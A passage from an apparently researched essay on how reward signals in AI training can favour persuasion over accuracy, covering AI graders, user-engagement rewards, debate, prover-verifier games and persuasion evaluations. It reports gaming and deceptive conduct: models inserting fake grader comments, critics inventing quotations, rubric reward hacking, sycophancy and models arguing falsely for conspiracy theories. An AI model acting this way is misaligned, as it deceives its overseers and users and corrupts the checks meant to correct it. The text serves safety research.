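In the reading and programming experiments, approval rose even though the models got no better at either task. Indirect selection predicts this, and general ability explains it poorly. Similarly, customers' satisfaction in the simulated shop rose while the assistant's claims became less reliable.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the reward was still a model of human preferences, but training also improved accuracy once that model was given the story.

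So whether approval rewards convincing errors seems to depend on whether the rater can check the answer, as the worked examples in the last section would predict. The shop customer couldn't see the features, and the person booking a trip couldn't see that the booking had failed. But these experiments made checking unusually hard, so they probably overstate the effect across the full range of questions people ask a chatbot.

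It is less clear whether this training makes a model better at changing people's minds about other things. Wen and colleagues' evaluators came to believe false answers, and El and Zou's participants found the trained model's descriptions more appealing. But none of these studies measured people's opinions about a tax or an election before and after they talked to a model. A model could become very good at making a wrong answer look right without getting better at arguing for a higher minimum wage. Learning to flatter might not help either, since agreeing with someone doesn't help talk them out of their view.

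Researchers could test whether rewarding approval selects for persuasion by training one copy of a model on users' approval and another on verifiable rewards. Each copy would then discuss policy with people, both with and without an instruction to persuade, following the design of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If the copy trained on approval changed people's views more than the other when instructed to persuade, rewarding approval would be selecting for persuasive skill. If it changed them more only without the instruction, training would have changed its propensity to persuade and left its capability about the same. If both copies improved equally, general ability would be the better explanation.

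## Rewards from automatic checks, AI graders and user behaviour

Human raters supply only part of the reward in current training. Developers also use automatic checks, AI graders and records of user behaviour, and these rewards differ in how much they favour a convincing answer. Two papers from Meta describe such a mix in unusual detail.

### What Meta disclosed

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement. The main reward came from annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or react with an emoji.

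In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on Meta's general assistant, Meta AI. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a reward for replies likely to get a heart emoji, with a weight of up to 0.3.

Even these papers leave gaps. Nie and colleagues give formulas for engagement but don't say which behaviour they counted, which could be messages, minutes or something else. OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward when training its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. These accounts come mostly from one company, and partly from an entertainment product, so they are a poor guide to the mix of rewards used to train ChatGPT or Claude today.

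### Verifiable rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards are useful only where there is a correct answer to check against. The check involves no reader who could be persuaded, so a wrong solution scores zero however confident and well organised it is.

Say a model writes 16 solutions to a problem, eight in a confident tone and eight in a hesitant one, and half of each group are correct. The average reward is 0.5 for both tones, so training favours neither. If six of the confident solutions and two of the hesitant ones were correct, training would make the model sound more confident, but only because the confident solutions were correct more often.

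This depends on the quality of the check. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was also automatic, but wrong programs could earn it by passing the two easiest tests.

Verifiable rewards could still make a model more persuasive by making it more capable. A model that improves at long proofs may also get better at keeping an argument consistent or finding the weak point in an objection. The evidence for this is indirect. In the study of 19 models, larger models with identical post-training were more persuasive, which suggests that ability matters, but this comparison did not test the effect of extra training on mathematics. The most persuasive models in that study also relied on facts, and practice at algebra teaches a model very little about housing or tax, so the effect may be fairly small.

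### How an AI grader turns criteria into a reward

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a common substitute, tested on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. An AI grader then checks the answer from the model being trained against the rubric, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

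Suppose someone asks whether to put ice on a burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising against ice, 3 for recommending 20 minutes under cool running water, and 1 for explaining why ice does harm. An answer that advises against ice, explains why and adds "cool it with water" should get 6 points out of 9. A careless grader might accept the vague advice about water and give the answer all 9.

Grading with a rubric leaves less room for general impressions than asking a rater which answer is better, because the rubric lists particular content. It also rewards answers that cover many points, which could teach a model to make more claims in each answer. In the experiments on policy, making more claims was the feature most closely linked to persuasive impact. I have found no measurement of whether rubrics have this effect. If they do, they select for persuasion indirectly, which would be fairly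 harmless if the rubric's points were correct.

### What changes an AI grader's verdict

Irrelevant features of an answer can sway an AI grader, as they can a human reader. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave graders pairs of answers, one better than the other, and then changed a single feature. They tested two models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often graders chose the answer with the added feature.

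| Added feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median of the 2026 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −1 |
| Padding in the better answer | +9 | −4 | −12 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −22 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | +6 | −14 | −36 |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | −16 | −61 | −68 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | +17 | 0 | +7 |

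A model trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo as its grader could raise its score by padding its answers or inventing sources. The 2026 graders would discourage both, so worries based on older graders are partly out of date. But the newer graders often rejected the better answer because of its tone or citation. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and sometimes implausible, and the emotional rewriting may have made answers less clear.

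The direction of a bias also depends on the grader. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models favoured padded answers, a Claude model favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger graders were less biased towards length but still had some bias. A majority vote of several graders helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

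Confidence may be a bigger problem than length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models gave lower marks to answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. However, Hosking and colleagues found that people rated assertive answers more highly, so human raters may not be much safer. Training a model on a reward that penalises uncertainty would lead it to drop justified doubts. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test hedged wording, so their results don't show whether the newest graders still have this bias.

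Claims of authority also influence graders. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as coming from a language model or an unknown source lower still. Their written explanations never mentioned the labels, so a developer who read only the explanations would miss the bias.

Letting a grader check the facts doesn't always stop it from being misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two graders that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. The one that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert still marked the work as failed.

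### Persuading the grader

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested persuasion more directly. They had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to mathematics problems, added a persuasive sentence to each, and asked 14 models to score the solutions from 0 to 5. In one version of the sentence, they told the grader that the method matched reasoning it had consistently supported. In others, they flattered the grader, claimed an expert's approval or mentioned how much effort the solution had taken.

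The detailed results cover four graders and six sets of problems. The appeal to effort raised scores in 23 of the 24 cases, the appeal to consistency in 22, and the appeal to pity in only seven. The increases were small, at most about 8%. For example, the appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set from 3.88 to 4.19. Warning the graders about persuasion reduced the effect but didn't remove it. All 14 models are now old, so newer ones may be less affected by these appeals.

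A small bias can still matter in training, because the algorithm compares several answers to the same question. If all of them contain the same error and one gains 0.1 points from a persuasive sentence, the algorithm reinforces that answer over the others.

Models can learn on their own to write sentences that raise their scores from an AI grader. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving high scores. The researchers stopped this by adding two grading criteria that check for such tricks. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) similarly tells its grader not to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves.

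Other failures are harder to spot. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with one grader and evaluated them with three others. When the training grader was weak, much of the improvement disappeared under the other graders. The models had learned to exploit mistakes like the one in the burn example, where the grader gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion.

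A stronger training grader reduced this problem but could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that rubric rewards kept diverging from a separate quality measure that training could not influence.

This is indirect selection for persuasion, but of an AI grader rather than a person. The claim "All instructions are followed" would persuade few people, and a grader that gives lower scores to emotional writing could even make a model's writing less moving. The risk to people is greater when the features that sway the grader also sway them, as a confident tone or an expert's supposed approval may.

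### What user behaviour rewards

Users produce feedback whenever they use a chatbot, at no cost to the developer. Each signal rewards something slightly different from a good answer.

| Signal | What it seems to show | What else it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another message soon afterwards | The user wants to continue | Leaving a question unresolved |
| Thumbs up | The user approves | Long answers, and flattery at the end of a chat |
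| Heart emoji | The user liked the reply a lot | A cheerful tone and early goodbyes |
| Copying text or accepting a suggestion | The text is good enough to use | Text whose faults appear only later |
| A purchase the user keeps | The user is satisfied with the choice | A poor choice the user never recognises |

Han and colleagues ran an experiment with hearts, which only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received. They trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 hearts, then tested the resulting assistants on real users. The version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, or roughly three extra per 10,000 messages. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16%.

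The assistant had become more cheerful and said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model had learned to say goodbye more often. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so a warm false answer could get as high a reward as a warm true one. Han and colleagues don't report whether false answers became more common.

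A reward for continued conversation would discourage those early goodbyes. Nie and colleagues tried predicting continued use and thumbs ratings, but decided that the predictions were too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer, and often gave one to a friendly farewell. The team still used the predictions to help choose which replies the model should imitate, which is a weaker form of selection.

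In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%, although the reward model for user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. Version 12 had started using too many emojis, among other problems. The team afterwards aimed to keep the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored a new version above its predecessor below 65%.

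Greater general ability is unlikely to explain the engagement gains. Version 7, the launch version, scored lower than the Llama model it started from on all eight standard tests, including a drop from 68.0% to 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems. But over the versions before launch, people increasingly preferred the model's replies to GPT-4o's, so training seems to have made the model more appealing rather than more knowledgeable.

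It is debatable whether this counts as direct selection for persuasion. Getting someone to stay in a conversation does change what they do, but people also stay because they are enjoying themselves. A model that is very good at keeping people talking might still be poor at changing their minds about tax policy, since some users leave when a model disagrees with them.

A habit can also become more common during training without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages. Similarly, an increase in persuasive language would not prove that a developer's reward had favoured it.

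*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that copying text and accepting suggestions depend both on whether users like an answer and on whether they have a reason to act. These actions look like more practical signals because people are unlikely to use text they consider worthless, but someone may enjoy a conversation about grief and copy none of it. A programmer also accepts a suggestion before running the code, so rewarding acceptance favours code that looks right.

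*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also suggests learning from later consequences, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, but most conversations have no such consequences.

### Whether developers have a signal for a changed mind

Some people doubt that any of these rewards can produce an exceptionally persuasive AI. They argue that a model learns about people mostly by reading text, which teaches it to predict what someone will say but not how to influence them. People learn social skills by trying something, seeing the reaction and trying again. To train a model this way, a developer would have to hire huge numbers of people, which the sceptics expect to cost too much, or find a cheap substitute, which they expect to work badly.

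Models already beat expert persuaders in text conversation, and general ability and RLHF may have been enough for this, without any practice at changing minds. This only partly answers the sceptics, because the models in those experiments won mainly by supplying information quickly. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 rarely asked people what they knew or valued. A model with poor social skills could still be very persuasive to someone who wants facts.

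The cost argument looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues built a useful reward model for persuasion from about 56,000 conversations, and a large company could easily afford that many. Meta's advertising model learned from clicks the company already had. Chatbot developers also have records of users who state an opinion, argue about it and finally write something like "you've convinced me". A developer could reward the replies that led to such messages, or compare how many exchanges different models take to get one.

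Such messages are rare, but a developer with enough users could probably still collect enough of them. Meta needed about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts, at a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages. If only one message in 10,000 announced a change of mind, a developer would need a billion messages to collect 100,000 of them, which is plausible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users.

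The quality of the data is a better reason for doubt. Some people say they are convinced because they want to end an argument politely, while others change their minds a week later and never mention it. Those who dislike the argument may leave. People who say they are open to persuasion are also easier to persuade than most, and there is no control group to show what they would have thought without the conversation. A company could avoid many of these problems with a short survey before and after the conversation, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

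Practising on other AI models is the cheapest substitute, but the evidence is mixed. The simulated customers in El and Zou's study closely predicted real people's preferences. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors and found that a defendant's emotional statements could backfire, as they can with human jurors. But a model that practised on the graders in Hwang and colleagues' study might mostly learn to mention how hard it had worked.

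Neither of Meta's papers lists whether users changed their minds among its signals, although Han and colleagues suggest trying users' trust as a signal in future. Rewarding trust would be closer to rewarding persuasion than rewarding heart reactions is, and it could favour an assistant that seems reliable over one that admits its mistakes.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of persuasion matters. Verifiable rewards and wider knowledge could keep improving a model's arguments without feedback from people it has persuaded. If the sceptics are right about social skill, models trained this way should keep doing badly where success depends on finding out what a particular person knows, as o3 did against the program in Moore and colleagues' game. If newer models start to win that game without having practised on people, general ability is probably enough for this kind of persuasion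 too.

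## Training methods meant to reward truth over persuasion

A persuasive model isn't necessarily a problem. A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug that works helps that patient. Developers could therefore aim for a model that convinces people of true claims much more easily than of false ones.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a model then convinces her of it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is true, for someone who knows only that the model convinced her:

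new odds = old odds × (chance of convincing her if the claim is true / chance of convincing her if it is false)

If a model convinces people of 80% of the true claims it argues for and 40% of the false ones, a claim that started at even odds of being true has odds of 2 to 1 once someone is convinced of it. If the model convinces people of 80% of both, the odds stay even, so a person's being convinced is no evidence for the claim.

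Researchers can measure the gap in persuasiveness between true and false answers by having the same model argue for both on questions with known answers. They also have to allow for people's prior beliefs, which accounted for much of this gap in the quiz experiments.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

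The table shows the average change in belief. Except in the third row, the researchers allowed the models to lie.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
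| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for the theories as against them. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok were better at arguing for them. On average, then, true claims had no consistent advantage, but they more often produced very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

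A one-line instruction to be accurate cut the share of false claims in GPT-4o's arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%, and reduced the effect of those arguments by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction in effect came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as it had been told to. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its arguments had 64% of the effect they had without the instruction.

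Accurate facts can still mislead. When the model had to argue truthfully for a theory, belief in the theory still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A reward based on checking each claim separately would miss it.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other new models without any instruction to be accurate. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. This shows that a developer can release a capable model that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories. It doesn't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it did argue for them, or which part of OpenAI's training caused the behaviour.

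Two other results are encouraging. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than at the start. However, the correction came immediately, and people were told that the AI had misled them. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

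Participants' ratings did not reliably favour the truth either. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. Across all four experiments, overall ratings were slightly higher when the AI argued against the theory, counting only conversations where it followed its instructions. A developer training on such ratings could reward either side.

### Debate

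In those conversations, nobody challenged the model. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising models more capable than their supervisors, adds an opponent:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and argue for different answers.
2. They take turns, and each can respond to what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
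4. If the developer is using debate for training, the winning arguments earn a reward.

Debate training assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a judge who hears only one side accepts 85% of true answers and 75% of false ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a truthful model averages only 0.10 more than a lying one. If an opponent's objections help the judge pick the true answer 80% of the time, the truthful side averages 0.8 and the lying side 0.2, a much stronger incentive to tell the truth. But if the opponent can make true answers look doubtful, and the judge picks the true answer only 45% of the time, the lying side averages more reward and training favors lying.

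*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that debate training rewards truth over persuasion only if changes to the debaters that raise the judge's score also tend to raise factual accuracy. The survey warns that this may stop being true once the debaters become much more capable than the judge.

Two results from 2024 made debate look promising. Khan and colleagues used questions about short stories that the debaters, but not the judge, could read. They generated several arguments for each turn and kept the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a model by having it debate itself on the same kind of question (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). A member of the team says in a talk about this work,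 *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that judges became more accurate as the debater improved, and that no other method the team tested showed a significant gain of this kind.

According to the talk, the team trained its own judge because the AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Training can't reward the truth if the judge agrees with almost anyone, however good the debaters are.

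These results may depend on the story being hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank in earlier studies when the judge could read the passage. Some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see. Such quotes would help someone asking about a report they haven't read, but not someone trying to follow a difficult proof.

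### Later tests with people and AI judges

Newer studies have tested debate on questions people already have beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, either after a debate or after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate led to more accurate judgements, though it helped sceptics less than people who accepted the scientific consensus. It also reduced sceptics' overconfidence.

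*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants who instead had a single adviser, which argued for the true answer half the time, finished at about 50%. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the final nine-point difference between them could be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved on people's starting beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than the adviser.

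Judgements that are right 58% of the time would also make a noisy reward. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65% by combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence. They reached 75% by keeping only the judgements that people were at least 85% confident in, but this meant discarding nearly three-quarters of them.

AI judges were less consistent. When the judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

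Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. They used five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarise the objections rather than check them.

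Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but a developer could check both conditions before using debate in training.

### Training models to win debates

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most direct evidence on training. The researchers trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned more reward the less the judge accepted the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

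Without a critic, the model soon learned to persuade the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained these fake comments.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one, while training with a verifiable reward reached 77.3%. The main benefit was stability, which would matter for questions without an answer key, where the developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall.

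However, the critic also learned to persuade unfairly. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters for emphasis.

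The same model played both solver and critic, so training that made its solutions more accurate also rewarded it for bluffing. The bluffing might spread to ordinary conversations, as references to goblins did in OpenAI's models. Kenton and colleagues leave debate's effects on persuasion, deception and sycophancy to future work.

They also tried using the known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although in a separate test it learned to recognise correct solutions well. Knowing the truth and getting a judge to accept it seem to be separate skills, so a more accurate model won't necessarily be more persuasive about true claims.

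Other results from 2026 are also mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues got more accurate solutions by training debaters on easier mathematics, but that the critic in that work increasingly won with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* addresses the concern that, on questions that are hard to check, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. The team simulated training by generating many arguments and keeping the winners. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning improved it little further.

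The 2024 finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate doesn't hold in every setting. In mathematics, a critic can keep a model honest if the judge is good enough and the developer limits the critic's tricks. In most conversations about politics or personal advice, the judge has nothing as firm as a calculation to check.

### Persuasion or truth as the objective

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They started with 35 short instructions that told debaters, for example, to use statistics, flatter the opponent or invent data. In each of 20 rounds, they dropped the worst half of the instructions and had a model write new versions of the best. One run rewarded instructions that won debates, whether or not the winning answer was true. The other rewarded pairs of instructions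 that together led the judge to the right answer.

They then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new questions. The table shows the difference in percentage points. A large positive number means the instructions did much worse on new questions. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
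|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The best-known result, an advantage of 13.9 points for persuasion, comes from the smallest model and only three questions. With 100 questions, the differences were much smaller, and for the middle-sized model the difference favoured truth. The test sets were as small as the sets used for selection, so the results for three questions depend heavily on which stories the researchers used.

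A small difference also doesn't mean high accuracy, since instructions that do equally badly on both sets would have a difference of zero. Reedi and colleagues report that instructions selected for persuasion often matched the others on new questions, and that instructions that won more debates also produced more accurate judges (correlation 0.89). But that correlation covers every type of instruction, including one the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably inflates it.

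The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it is weak evidence about what training would do. In one run, the deceptive instructions overtook the rational ones in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues accept that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception, and suggest rewarding truth as well.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier games are meant to make answers easier to check. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues tested on mathematics in 2024, a small model, the verifier, learns from known answers to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, then trains in two roles. The verifier has to accept a solution for the prover to earn a reward, but the helpful role rewards correct solutions and the sneaky role rewards wrong ones. The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions, and the process repeats.

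If a sneaky solution hides a wrong step behind "it is easy to see that", for example, the verifier can learn to distrust that phrase. The helpful prover then has to write such steps out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues found this training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on approval made errors harder to find for people with limited time.

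The method assumes that the small verifier misses roughly the same errors as people. If a feature of a solution persuades people but doesn't affect the verifier, training won't remove it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question well. Training also needs known answers, so it works best where developers could already use a verifiable reward. But it makes the solution itself easier to check, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't ensure.

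A model trained to be both correct and checkable tends to be less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a drawback known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The paper proves that in the game's stable outcomes the translator's rewrites are both faithful and checkable, and it reports experiments in which the tax did not appear. Faithfulness matters because a translator that covered up the errors in a wrong solution would make it more convincing.

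### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for being as confident as its accuracy justifies. A model is calibrated if, say, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Developers can encourage this by asking the model for a probability, p, that its answer is right and subtracting a penalty from its reward:

penalty = (p − y)²

The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the confidence the model reports and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If such answers are right a share q of the time, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.36 if it reports 95%. Overstating its confidence therefore raises the model's average penalty, whereas the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave assertive answers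 higher scores.

This reward doesn't require a human judge, but it works only on questions with known answers. It also scores only the stated number, so a model could report 60% confidence at the end of an answer whose wording makes readers feel certain. To prevent this, the developer would have to score the confidence that readers take from the whole answer. Even then, a calibrated model could argue very well for a false claim when instructed to, because the reward affects the confidence it expresses in its own answers, not how well it can argue.

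### Penalising sycophancy

Lowering the reward whenever an answer agrees with the user is the simplest way to penalise sycophancy. It would also teach a model to contradict people needlessly, because users are often right, as they were in much of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data.

A better method is to ask the same question several times and change only the opinion the user expresses. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, first neutrally and then after saying she is sure he can't. The model loses reward if its answer changes. This assumes that the grader can distinguish an opinion from new evidence, such as a clause in her contract that limits deductions to unpaid rent.

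A model could earn the full reward for consistency by giving everyone the same wrong answer. It could also pass such a test and still steer certain users, as some of Williams and colleagues' models did. A model that never flatters anyone might still talk people into false beliefs they didn't hold before.

### Philosophy and other questions without known answers

Most of these methods need known answers, either for training or to confirm that the judge is reliable, and philosophy has very few. By Barnes's argument about feedback, training a model on professional philosophers' grades would reward whatever sounds right to them. A very capable and well-meaning model could convince people of a mistaken ethical view that they would act on for a long time. Formal proofs would help only with the few questions that can be stated formally, and even a valid proof can start from a false premise.

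One proposed remedy is to penalise a model for false arguments that human judges approve. The developer would find these by collecting arguments on questions with provable answers. Suppose a model gives a flawed proof that most mathematicians on a panel accept, and a computer check then finds the error. Ordinary training on the panel's approval would reward the proof, but this method would penalise it, with a larger penalty the more people it had convinced. The hope is that the model would become worse at arguing for false conclusions in general.

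The proposal's author doubts it would work, because the model might only pretend to be unpersuasive to earn the reward. Lessons from mathematics might also not carry over to philosophy, where misleading arguments can rely on tricks specific to the subject, such as a word that changes meaning partway through. Nobody could train directly against those tricks without first agreeing on which arguments are misleading.

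Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic about human judges. It proposes having philosophers evaluate models' philosophical competence, which could produce some models better at philosophy than people are today. It also considers whether very capable models will be good at philosophy without special training.

The disagreement is partly about whether philosophers can recognise good arguments they couldn't have come up with themselves. Researchers could get some evidence by asking philosophers to write careful arguments, plant a subtle fallacy in half of them, and have a model make all the arguments as convincing as possible. If other philosophers still caught most of the fallacies, their grades would be a reasonable reward for at least this part of philosophy. If they caught fewer as the model became more persuasive, training on their grades would make the problem worse.

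## How developers test for persuasion and what they publish

A developer who changes a model's rewards to favour the truth also needs to know how the change affected the model's persuasiveness. The available tests measure different things, and OpenAI and Google disagree about whether to run them before releasing a model.

### Kinds of test

Human trials of the kind described earlier are the most direct test of persuasion. In a cheaper version, people judge written arguments instead of talking to a model, as in OpenAI's test with posts from r/ChangeMyView and Anthropic's 2024 measurements. This version doesn't measure how much more persuasive a model is in conversation, a difference of about three points in the study of 19 models. Both versions are still expensive, and researchers can't ethically test whether a model can recruit participants to a terrorist group.

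Some researchers therefore have a language model play the target. It might start sceptical of a claim and rate its agreement again after each message. Others set up contests between models. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. These tests are quick and easy to repeat, but a model can win by exploiting a habit of its opponent that people don't share. Simulated targets predicted people's choices well in El and Zou's study but poorly in Moore and colleagues' game.

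A fourth kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe one from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They argue that an attempt that fails with one person may work on another, and that a model can make a huge number of attempts cheaply. The test also doesn't expose anyone to the harmful arguments.

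### FAR.AI's test of willingness

The test, called the Attempt to Persuade Eval, uses 600 statements, with 100 in each of six categories. They range from harmless facts and opinions through controversial issues and conspiracy theories to handing control to an AI and plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping. Each conversation works as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays a user whose belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100, and writes a message explaining why.
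2. The model under test has an instruction to persuade this user that the statement is right, "as if your life depends on it".
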